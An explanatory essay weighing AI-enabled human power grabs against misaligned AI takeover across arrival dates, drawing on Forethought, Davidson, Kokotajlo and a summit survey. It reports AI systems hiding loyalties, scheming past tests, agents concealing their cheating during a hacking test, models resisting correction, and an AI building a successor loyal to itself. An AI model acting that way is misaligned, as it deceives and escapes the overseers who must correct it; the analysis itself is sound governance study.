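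He also expects people to be able to plant hidden loyalties before AI systems can scheme successfully on their own. A million AI researchers could work together on getting a model past every test, whereas a scheming model would have to work out how to pass them alone. If he's right, there will be a period when a well-hidden goal in an AI probably came from a person. That period might last years in a slow takeoff but only weeks in a fast one, in which case the two dangers would arrive almost together.

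### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Obedient AI armies and AIs with hidden loyalties aren't much use until governments and militaries rely on AI. Exclusive access could matter sooner, because it only requires that a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. They could use it for hacking, weapons design, political strategy or propaganda, or to work out how to get the army on their side.

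A short timeline does the most damage by widening the gap between a company's best AI and what the public can use. Companies use new models internally for months before they release them. If a company holds its best model back for three months, the public is three months behind. But if automated research made AI improve ten times as fast, then even with the same release policy, a three-month delay would leave the public behind by two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

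Access to the best AI could also become unequal inside the company. Many employees can now use versions of the newest models with few safety restrictions because their work requires it. If AI does that work, perhaps only senior leaders will have such access. Executives could demand unmonitored use to save time, and officials could demand it on national security grounds. When Davidson and his colleagues wrote in 2025, no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, so outsiders might not know how far behind the companies they were.

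More time would probably reduce the risk of a human power grab. Opposition parties, courts and journalists could learn to use strong AI themselves, and more companies might catch up with the leaders. But rising training costs push smaller developers out however long the timeline is. Forethought cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

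### How likely Davidson thinks a coup is

In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was "10% or something". He would have put the risk of a coup at about 2% based on existing political trends, ignoring AI.

Davidson gave no number for the next five years. He said he wouldn't see a risk on that scale if AI couldn't speed up its own development, because AI is much worse at controlling robots than at coding. But he couldn't rule out AI research being automated in three years, a few people controlling superintelligence in four, and a power grab a year after that. His near-term worry therefore depends on both a short timeline and a fast takeoff.

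He also thinks the danger will probably emerge and be settled within about four years, perhaps without an election in between. After that, AI systems that uphold the law could make coups harder than they are now. If so, most of the 10% comes from a few years around the arrival of very powerful AI, whenever that is, rather than building up steadily over 30 years.

This means that the 10% figure can't tell us whether short timelines are worse. AI accounts for about 8 of the 10 percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and that it adds 12 points of risk if it comes early and 4 if it comes late. The average is 8. It would also be 8 if the risk were the same in both cases. The reasons for thinking early arrival is worse have to come from somewhere else, such as missing laws and sudden gaps in ability. (Taylor later estimated the chance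 of a coup for each arrival date separately.)

Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups should perhaps rank second in importance, behind AI takeover. But he thought they were more important at the margin, because so few people work on them. That argument also applies to long timelines, though short ones leave less time for more people to start working on them.

### Why success at alignment doesn't remove the danger

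*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines an apparent dilemma. A misaligned superintelligence may take over, but if it is aligned, the people it obeys may use it to take over. They probably couldn't do this with a misaligned one, because they couldn't get it to carry out a plan.

In the simplest version of the argument, this is true by definition, since a fully aligned AI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject that version. They say alignment always has a target, the people whose goals the AI is supposed to serve. Aligning an AI to one president endangers everyone else, whereas aligning it to everybody whose interests count morally leaves nobody out. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI might be aligned enough not to take over without being a reliable tool for a dictator. It could also be obedient enough to help with one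 catastrophic act and still be dangerous when nobody is misusing it.

They still think the tradeoff is real in practice, because the same techniques can train a model toward different goals. Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to make it helpful, honest and harmless, but someone else could use the same method to make it loyal to a particular person or group. A small amount of further training can undo much of the original training. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude to follow Anthropic's constitution, which is a much broader target than the user's wishes. The same method with a different document might produce a model loyal to a general.

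Davidson argues that a president could attempt a coup with AI that only seems aligned, which weakens the tradeoff further. Widespread knowledge that nobody has solved alignment would deter a sensible president. On this view, solving alignment raises the risk of a coup mainly by making leaders confident enough to try. False confidence is worse, because a coup could succeed with secretly misaligned AI, which might then replace the president.

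So the tradeoff isn't strict, but avoiding it takes more than good training, because somebody also has to choose a broad target and stop insiders from changing it later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find that most social measures, such as outside risk assessments and weaker competition between developers, probably reduce both dangers. They also think society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover, since misuse depends on who has access and who is watching them. That is a reason to think short timelines make power grabs relatively worse, because laws and oversight are among the best defenses against them and take a long time to build.

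### Kokotajlo: one catastrophe or the other

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a race to superintelligence leads to disaster whether or not alignment works. In September 2026, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quoted a post in which he wrote that companies can't control even today's AI. He argued that if they did manage to control superintelligence, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history", with AI systems obeying a tiny group of people.

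*AI 2027* tells a version of this as a story with two endings. The leading American company finds signs that its best AI is working against it, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it while China is close behind. In one ending they keep using it, the AI builds a successor loyal to itself, and humanity eventually dies out. In the other they slow down, switch to AI whose reasoning people can read, and end up with a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Humanity survives, but the 2028 election is mostly fair only because the committee allows it.

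The second ending is much better, but it's hard to find it reassuring. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo described a future directed by "the values of one to 10 minds". He said nobody can choose those values for now, because alignment is unsolved. Solving it would let somebody choose them, and a race makes it likely that very few people would have a say.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that there was a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. His team's forecasts have moved earlier since then. He compared the humans at a fully automated company to a board of directors, relying on explanations written by AI while everything moved faster and faster. His five-minute talk was entirely about misalignment, but such a board is also what worries Davidson, since whoever sits on it commands the whole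 workforce.

Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports how large such a workforce already is. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in one cybersecurity test. Around 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, and agents spent days hiding how they had cheated. Nobody ordered that attack. An executive who wanted to carry out a similar one would need agents that were better at following orders, but wouldn't have to persuade 700 people to take part.

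Kokotajlo asked the Senate for much more openness from AI companies. He also asked that they use far less of their computing power for AI research, perhaps 10%, compared with about half at OpenAI and Anthropic now. Openness would help against both dangers, because outsiders can't guard against a coup plot or a misaligned model if they don't know what a company has built.

According to Liu, the senators disagreed about whether the United States could risk slowing down. Joni Ernst said China wouldn't pause. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely. Gallego may well be right, but a government that insists on controlling its AI might also use it to stay in power. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia are at "very large risk" of an executive coup, because their leaders have already removed most of the checks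 on their power.

### Whether software alone can seize a country

The best objection to this view, at least on very short timelines, is that seizing power requires control of the streets. Robots that can replace soldiers don't exist yet, and building an army of them takes factories. If AI automates research in 2027, the troops will still be human, and they may not accept orders from a chief executive who has a very capable AI.

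Forethought answers that the plotter could hack the military's existing autonomous weapons, or use AI to design new ones and build them secretly in automated factories. Historically, a few battalions have been enough to seize power when they could stop other units from intervening. It adds that a head of state might not need new weapons, since AI could help with surveillance, propaganda and selective prosecutions.

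These answers are much stronger for a head of state than for a company. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that existing drones might be enough for a coup, but that the regular military could take back control unless something else held it off, such as a president who backed the plot. He was unsure whether exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI in the military. He thought it would be if one accepts the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence, such as the claim that it could quickly invent overwhelming weapons.

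Hacking is a less certain route to a coup than it sounds. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told the Senate hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker toward the network that ran the equipment and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default login details. A superintelligence would do better, but military networks are also better defended than a water utility's. The shorter the timeline, the more this kind of coup depends on a fast takeoff to make up for the lack of robots.

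### Whether rival developers would prevent it

If several companies have equally good AI, each can help governments and the public defend themselves against the others. They can also examine one another's models for hidden loyalties. A military that buys from three suppliers is much harder to capture than one with a single supplier, because a plotter would have to get all three to cooperate.

This is a good defense against a corporate coup, provided that nobody is far ahead. It does less to stop a president. Filan asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to resist, and Davidson answered that they couldn't install it on the government's robots or give it an official's legal powers. A rival company can't gain that legal authority by building a better model. Suppliers could still refuse to sell AI without safeguards, and Forethought notes that a government can't change a supplier's terms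 of service by itself. Refusing only works if the companies agree on the safeguards before the government needs the product, because a company that holds out alone may lose the contract.

If the government merged the leading companies into a single project, there would be no rivals left to refuse.

### Whether AI would refuse to help

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and could train them to refuse to help with coups. Forethought recommends this, and wants AI to follow the law and to refuse to plant hidden loyalties in its successors. If that worked, it would restore a check similar to soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

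One problem with relying on models to refuse is that most of the work of a coup looks ordinary. Lobbying is legal, and finding a security hole is the first step toward fixing it. There might be nothing a model should refuse in any single conversation, which is why Davidson and his colleagues also want companies to keep logs and review patterns of use over time. Another problem is that users keep finding ways around refusals, and in 2025 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung saw no compelling reason to expect that developers would find a way to prevent this.

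Insiders are even harder to guard against, because an executive who controls training can remove the model's refusal to help or use an internal version that never had it. A model could only prevent this by resisting its own developers, who might then be unable to correct it if it turned out to be misaligned. Research that makes a model's goals harder to change has the same drawback. It would protect a good model from a would-be dictator, but it would also make a misaligned model harder for anyone to correct.

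Refusals would still stop some attempts. Davidson and his colleagues suspect that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend months dismantling safeguards. A president who had to retrain the army's AI before using it would need engineers, or other AI systems that would do it, and some of them might report the plan. On a short timeline, companies would have to build those refusals into the models they are training now.

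## The view that longer timelines shift concern towards human power

If AI systems don't automate AI research until 2040, people will have had more than a decade to work out how to control them. Governments and companies will have had just as long to use weaker AI in ways that make them depend less on everyone else. Some people therefore think that the longer this automation takes, the larger the share of the remaining danger that comes from humans.

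Longer timelines can shift concern towards human power even if they reduce both risks, as long as they reduce the risk of AI takeover by a larger proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of AI takeover is 30% if AI comes early and 10% if it comes late, while the risk of a human power grab is 12% and 9%. A power grab then goes from less than half as likely as an AI takeover to nearly as likely.

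### What extra years do for safety

Taylor and MacAskill, at Forethought, expect that if advanced AI arrives later, takeoff will be slower, the safety field will be bigger, and general knowledge will be greater. Arrival in 2035 or 2045 would add eight to eighteen years of progress in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, and some of that progress may help with alignment.

Some solutions also take a long time to think of. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union tried to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets. Each side needed to see that the other was destroying its planes. Eventually someone suggested cutting the bombers in half with a circular saw, so that spy planes could see the wreckage. Countries that want to check each other's AI projects might need years to come up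 with a comparable method.

But most of these benefits also help against power grabs. Taylor and MacAskill expect a slower takeoff to give some protection against coups, because institutions would have more time to respond. The sudden coup that Davidson worries about may become less likely with time, at least if legislators act before armies have large numbers of robots. The argument that humans remain a lasting danger depends more on a gradual process than on a sudden coup.

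### How rulers could come to need people less

Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who pay the taxes, staff the army and mostly obey the law without being forced to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this reason without any sudden jump in its abilities. They point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed educated workers and invested in schools, which helped both places become democracies about two generations later. In states that live off oil, by contrast, rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less need to listen to anyone else.

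AI could put any government in the position of an oil state. If AI companies paid most of the tax, AI systems ran the ministries and machines did the policing, the government would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Each step might look sensible at the time, because crime might fall, services might improve, and a country that kept its human officials might fall behind rivals that didn't. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would keep unemployed people fed, but it could make the political problem worse, because citizens would depend on the government while having less influence over it.

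Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that humans in general could lose influence to systems that nobody is really steering. This differs from both a human power grab and the usual idea of an AI takeover. But such a loss of influence would make it much easier for a leader to stay in power illegitimately.

Some of this has already begun. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes existing authoritarian practices cheaper, extends their reach and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for them, rather than creating new ones. Its examples include mass surveillance and control of information, and it notes that these practices also appear in countries with no history of authoritarian rule.

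Rose Hadshar, who worked with Davidson on Forethought's coup report, described to 80,000 Hours how an American version might end. Elections still take place, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favor the companies that built them. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and happily go along, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment.

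Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which explains why such a regime could last. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and a ruler with no rivals abroad wouldn't have to fear defeat in war.

### Whether the slow route needs a long timeline

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme power concentration if AI stayed at its current level forever. The danger she describes requires AI that can do most human work, so ten extra years of weaker AI may not add much to it. In her illustrative scenario for 80,000 Hours, a company automates AI research in 2029, and by 2035 its executives are powerful enough to dictate terms to other countries. All the gradual changes in this scenario happen after AI research is automated, on a fairly short timeline.

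A serious problem for the argument is that the slow route to concentrated power depends more on how long takeoff lasts than on when it starts. Longer timelines matter mainly because they probably go with slower takeoffs, and because governments may begin replacing people with AI that is good at office work but can't yet run a research lab.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) finds that gradual accounts also assume uninterrupted technological progress. But advanced AI might arrive late because progress stalled for ten years, and rulers would then spend much of the wait with AI that couldn't replace their officials.

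*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Dictatorships control people through threats, but they can't threaten an AI agent with prison. AI also crosses borders easily, and automation would leave these states with many angry, unemployed citizens. But the argument depends on AI being "unalignable". If extra years of research make AI obedient, a dictator's AI agents won't rebel, and unemployed citizens will face AI police that never refuse an order.

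Success at alignment would also weaken the deterrent Davidson describes, a leader's fear of attempting a coup with unreliable AI. But 80,000 Hours expects that voters, journalists and most powerful people would still resist a power grab, because nearly all of them would lose out. Later AI would give them more time to organize, provided they could still tell what was happening.

Longer timelines probably reduce the risk of a human power grab less than they reduce the risk from misaligned AI, though even this depends on what governments do with the extra years. These arguments do not show that the human risk grows with time. China is more likely to lead if advanced AI arrives later, which is a separate reason to expect the human risk to persist.

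### When work on human power does most good

Taylor and MacAskill separately argue that preventing a coup does more good if AI comes late, because it improves the future only if AI systems don't take over anyway. In the invented numbers from earlier, the chance of avoiding AI takeover is 70% on the early date and 90% on the late one. A project that would make a future without AI takeover 2% better is then worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4% on the early date and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8% on the late one. That is almost 30% more, even if the danger from people is the same on both dates.

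That assumes the project could achieve as much in both cases, which Taylor and MacAskill are unsure about. By 2045 people would understand the problem better and have more money to spend on it. But many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, and they would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. If the project could improve the late future by only 1.5%, it would be worth 1.35%, slightly less than on the early date. Taylor and MacAskill only tentatively recommend that people doing this sort of work focus on the later dates.

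### The February 2026 survey

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees. The summit is a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to share their answers publicly.

The organizers asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all fell between 2027 and 2045. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, partly because nine people answered 70% or more.

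Respondents then rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, got a mean of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover got a mean of −0.14, equivalent to eight people answering "less" and everyone else wanting no change.

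The lean against work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned toward more of this work. The median date was 2033, so the later group made up at least half of the respondents.

This fits the view that longer timelines make misaligned AI less pressing. It doesn't show that people with longer timelines were keener on work against human takeover than people with shorter ones, because the organizers describe how views differed by timeline only for misaligned AI.

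The organizers also found a correlation of −0.25 between respondents' AGI dates and their risk estimates, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to think the risk was higher. The correlation is weak. Differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and if the two were unrelated, a sample of 59 people would still show a correlation that size by chance about once in 18 tries. The risk question also didn't separate misaligned AI from a human power grab, since a permanent dictatorship might count as disempowerment, and respondents disagreed about what that word covered.

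### What the survey can't show

One critic argued that the organizers had created an echo chamber. The critic said they mostly invited people from one cluster of opinion, representing perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, and gave them memos by prominent members of that cluster urging more work on AI-enabled human takeover. They then polled the attendees and, according to the critic, presented the result as what leaders in the field believe.

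An organizer replied that the effect was real but smaller than this suggested. Some people took the survey after seeing the memos and the agenda, which included talks on the topic. But the organizers soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and those about the risks of aligned AI were popular. The organizer thought many attendees probably answered before reading the memos, but didn't have full data. Another commenter said this missed the point, because several groups with different views, including supporters of a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, also care about existential risk. An attendee thought about half of those groups were decently represented.

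The critic also objected that the resource question was ambiguous. Respondents who pictured a growing budget could ask for more of everything, while those who pictured a fixed one had to cut something. One respondent said their answers mostly reflected which problems were most neglected. Respondents who wanted less work on misaligned AI therefore did not necessarily think it was the smaller danger.

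The summit survey also left out most people who doubt that AGI is near, since few of them become leaders in AI safety. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half of the median dates for full automation fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. These dates aren't necessarily better, because full automation is a harder milestone and forecasters have mostly underestimated progress since then, but they cover a much wider range than the summit's.

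The definition of AGI also matters because it included physical jobs. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. Someone who answered 2033 could therefore have expected automated AI research by about 2030, which is hardly a long timeline. Forecasts have also moved earlier since February. If the attendees' dates have moved too, some of those who wanted less work on misaligned AI may now be in the short-timeline group. They may also have had reasons unrelated to timelines, such as thinking alignment was going well.

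### Planning for a wide range of dates

Greenblatt made the case for focusing on short timelines in a comment on Toby Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. Ord thinks experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of dates. Ord's median date was 2038 for AI that was doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. The 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away.

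Even forecasters known for short timelines gave wide ranges. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast at the time, for when AI would match top experts at nearly all mental tasks, by American presidential term. It gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

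Ord doesn't think this uncertainty lets people pick whichever date they like or wait for clearer evidence. Ord thinks governments should do more to prepare for early arrival, because they are least ready for it, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting too heavily on it. By 2035 there could be double-digit unemployment and a very different public mood about AI. Ord therefore advises people who take later dates seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. That seems especially wise for anyone worried about power grabs, since a powerful ally could later attempt one.

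Ord also defends projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Work against power grabs is at a similar stage to AI governance ten years ago. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the risk of AI-driven power grabs, and advised most others to keep it in mind for now because badly planned efforts could backfire.

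*Broad Timelines* discounts a slow project by the chance that transformative AI arrives before the project has an effect. Ord thought there was a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that needed five years to have an effect would keep 80% of its expected value. With Greenblatt's 50% chance of automated AI research within five years, it would keep half. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's number should start a five-year project on human power only if finishing it in time would do at least twice as much good as the best quick alternative.

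One commenter on the essay thought people were hedging badly against short timelines. The commenter argued that much of the research on problems other than alignment assumes plenty of time, and that almost none of it addresses how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. The best answer the commenter knew of was to pause AI.

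## An estimate of both dangers for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Taylor and MacAskill quantified these arguments in January 2026, in an appendix to their note for Forethought. Each estimated how good the future would be if AI systems didn't take over, assuming fully automated AI research arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The estimates include the chance that a handful of people end up controlling nearly everything but not the chance of an AI takeover, so they don't compare the two dangers directly.

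### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Taylor and MacAskill measure the future on a scale from 0, its value after an AI takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. They then distinguish two ways to do good:

- **Takeover impact** is the cut in the chance of an AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future without one.
- **Trajectory impact** is the gain in the value of a future without an AI takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. Preventing coups belongs here.

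A single project can have both. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a newsletter version of the note, gives the formula for the total:

(P₂ − P₁) × K₁ + P₂ × (K₂ − K₁)

P is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and K is the value of the future if people avoid one, as a fraction of the best achievable future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project for detecting hidden goals in AI raises P from 70% to 72% and K from 0.20 to 0.21. Its takeover impact is the increase in P times the original K, or 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004. Its trajectory impact is the new P times the increase in K, or 0.72 × 0.01 = 0.0072. The total is 0.0112, or about 1.1% of the best achievable future.

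People who argue that short timelines deserve the most attention usually compare only how much they could reduce the risk of AI takeover at each date. Taylor and MacAskill's main point is that K matters too, because preventing an AI takeover does much less good if a dictatorship follows.

### The two authors' numbers

To estimate K, they assume that nearly all of the future's expected value comes from futures close to the best possible one, and that any of several failures in the next century would almost rule those out. K is then the chance of avoiding all the failures, which they calculate by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on having avoided the earlier failures. They also list a fifth, the chance of reaching a near-best future once all the failures are avoided, but set it to 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it varies. They think several of these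 assumptions are too strong.

| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme power concentration | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
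| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Product, as published** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| **Product, recalculated** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor and MacAskill both think the future is worth most if AI research is automated around 2035. On the published figures, Taylor values that future 29% more than the 2027 one, and MacAskill values it 54% more. So the same reduction in the risk of AI takeover is worth more in the 2035 scenario.

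Two of the published products don't match their factors. Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, which reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 times to about 1.75 times. MacAskill's multiply to 0.042, not 0.043, which raises that advantage from 1.58 times to 1.62 times. Neither correction changes the order of the three dates.

The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics, and they have little effect on the result. If superintelligence arrives later, there are more years in which somebody could use AI to make a terrible weapon before anybody has superintelligence to help defend against it. A very fast takeoff might prevent a war, because one side could win before the other realized it had a reason to fight.

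MacAskill and Taylor disagree most about values. Values are "good enough" if they would lead people to something near the best outcome after enough careful thought. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that very few people have such values, perhaps only those already sympathetic to a broadly utilitarian view, so his numbers are about a third of Taylor's or less. Someone with a less demanding idea of a good future would give far higher numbers.

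The last failure is that people settle on values too early, suppress ideas that turn out to be true, or can't strike bargains between different moral views. Taylor thinks an open society is most likely under the 2035 timeline and would help prevent this. MacAskill mostly agrees but is particularly unsure here. If AI produced extremely persuasive false ideologies, a state that controlled information might protect people from them better than an open society could.

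Power concentration also affects the estimate of values. A future run by 100 people does not count as extreme power concentration, which has a cutoff of 20 people, but both authors still mark it down under values because a smaller group is less likely to include anyone whose values are good enough. Their numbers for extreme power concentration therefore understate how much of the future they expect people to lose to rule by a small group.

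### Where the danger from people comes from

Taylor puts the chance of extreme power concentration at 24% for 2027, 20% for 2035 and 25% for 2045. The estimated danger from people is almost the same for 2027 and 2045, but rebuilding the totals from Taylor's reasons shows that its source changes almost completely.

Taylor estimates the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage, and puts the chance of extreme power concentration at about 50% if it does. For the United States, Taylor multiplies the chance of such an advantage by the chance of a coup.

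| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Chinese dominance | 10% × 50% = 5% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 50% × 50% = 25% |
| Through a US coup | 85% × 22% = 18.7% | 55% × 10% = 5.5% | 35% × 7% = 2.45% |
| **Total** | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.45% |
| **Taylor's published figure** | 24% | 20% | 25% |

The rebuilt total for 2045 is about 27%, slightly above the published 25%. The calculation also treats the danger as zero if no country gains a decisive advantage, which leaves out 5% of cases in 2027 and 15% in 2035 and 2045.

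A US coup accounts for almost four-fifths of the danger in 2027, but by 2045 Chinese dominance accounts for about nine-tenths. The estimated chance of a US coup falls partly because Taylor expects a slower takeoff and a better prepared country, and partly because the United States is less likely to lead in AI.

MacAskill reasons similarly. He puts the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage at 90% for 2027, 75% for 2035 and 60% for 2045. If one does, he puts the chance that it is the United States rather than China at 95%, 80% and 50%. He thinks the chance of an extreme concentration of power is 50% if China wins and 10 to 20% if the United States does. His total is 20% for both 2027 and 2045, and on these figures Chinese dominance accounts for about 2 percentage points of it in 2027 and 15 in 2045.

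So both estimates for the later dates depend heavily on China. Taylor and MacAskill give two reasons for expecting it to catch up. First, the United States now controls the supply chain for advanced chips, but China may learn to make its own. Second, they think a late burst of AI progress is more likely to come from producing huge numbers of chips than from better software, and China may be better at expanding factories quickly.

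Evidence from 2026 on how far Chinese models trail their rivals is mixed. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they could fall up to nine months behind. The causes include export controls, domestic chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). About a month earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had found the smallest gap yet, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's, a gap of about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year.

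These findings are compatible. Scores on one benchmark can be close even when one country takes many months to match the other's best systems, particularly near the top of the scale, where there is little room to improve. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that various evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Qian thinks many claims about China's advantages mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. This is a good reason to keep Taylor's 10% estimate for 2027 low, but a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast for 2045, since 19 years is long enough for a country to build a chip industry.

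The 50% figure for what happens after a Chinese victory matters just as much, and neither author derives it. At 25%, Taylor's totals for 2027, 2035 and 2045 would be about 21%, 13% and 15%, so the danger from people would be clearly lower on the later dates. At 75%, they would be about 26%, 28% and 40%, so the danger would grow with time.

### A rule for comparing the two dangers

Let p be the chance of an AI takeover, and c the chance of extreme power concentration if there is no AI takeover. Suppose that either outcome makes the future worthless, and that a future which avoids both is worth r. The expected value of the future is then:

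(1 − p) × (1 − c) × r

Lowering p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (1 − c) × r, and lowering c by one point adds 0.01 × (1 − p) × r. The first gain is larger when p is larger than c, so lowering the larger danger by a point adds more, whatever the value of r.

If p is 35% and c is 24%, AI systems take over in 35 of 100 possible futures. A small group takes over in 15.6 of the remaining 65, which leaves 49.4 good ones. Cutting p by one percentage point prevents one AI takeover, and that future then has a 76% chance of avoiding a takeover by a small group, so the expected gain is 0.76 good futures. Cutting c by a point gains only 0.65, because it helps only in the 65 futures where AI hasn't taken over.

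In this rule, c is the chance of extreme power concentration given that there is no AI takeover. If p is 20% and the overall chance of extreme power concentration is 16%, that 16% falls entirely within the 80% of futures without an AI takeover. So c is 16 ÷ 80 = 20%, and the two dangers are equal under the rule, although comparing the overall probabilities would make AI takeover look like the larger one.

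Taylor and MacAskill give no figures for p, so the ones below are illustrative assumptions of 35% for 2027, 20% for 2035 and 10% for 2045. They fall over time because Taylor and MacAskill think the risk of AI takeover is probably lower on longer timelines. The values of c and r come from Taylor's factors. Gains are percentages of the value of the best achievable future.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
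| Assumed chance of AI takeover (p) | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Taylor's chance of extreme power concentration (c) | 24% | 20% | 25% |
| Value if people avoid both (r) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Gain from a point off p | 0.21% | 0.27% | 0.16% |
| Gain from a point off c | 0.18% | 0.27% | 0.19% |

On these assumptions, reducing the risk of AI takeover is more valuable than reducing the risk of power concentration if AI arrives in 2027, equally valuable if it arrives in 2035, and less valuable if it arrives in 2045. Lowering either risk by one percentage point is worth most in the 2035 case, because the future without either catastrophe is better than in the other two cases.

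At each date, a point off p and a point off c differ little in value. In 2027 a point off p is worth 17% more, and in 2045 a point off c is worth 20% more. How hard each point is to get matters much more than these gaps. Even in 2027, a researcher should work on power grabs if the effort that cuts the danger of AI takeover by one point could instead cut the danger of a power grab by 1.2 points.

### What moves the crossover

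Changing p or c moves the date at which power concentration becomes the larger danger. The table uses Taylor's and MacAskill's values for c, and a third, constant value of 10%. The third is loosely based on Davidson's guess, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over 30 years. That is a different event, since his guess ignores China and a US coup need not put the world in the hands of 20 people, so it serves here only as a lower value. Dates between the three scenarios are estimated by assuming that the chances change in a straight line.

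| Chance of AI takeover for 2027, 2035 and 2045 | Crossover with Taylor's c | With MacAskill's c | With c at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5%, 10%, 5% | Before 2027 | Before 2027 | 2035 |
| 35%, 20%, 10% | 2035 | About 2039 | 2045 |
| 50%, 35%, 25% | 2045 | After 2045 | After 2045 |

Someone who agrees with Christiano that a full-speed race would carry roughly a 50% risk of AI takeover should therefore rank misaligned AI as the greater danger for most plausible arrival dates. But someone who thinks current alignment methods mostly work could reasonably rank power grabs higher even if AI arrives next year. The date after which power grabs become the greater danger would be later if a dictatorship preserved some of the future's value, and earlier if an AI takeover did.

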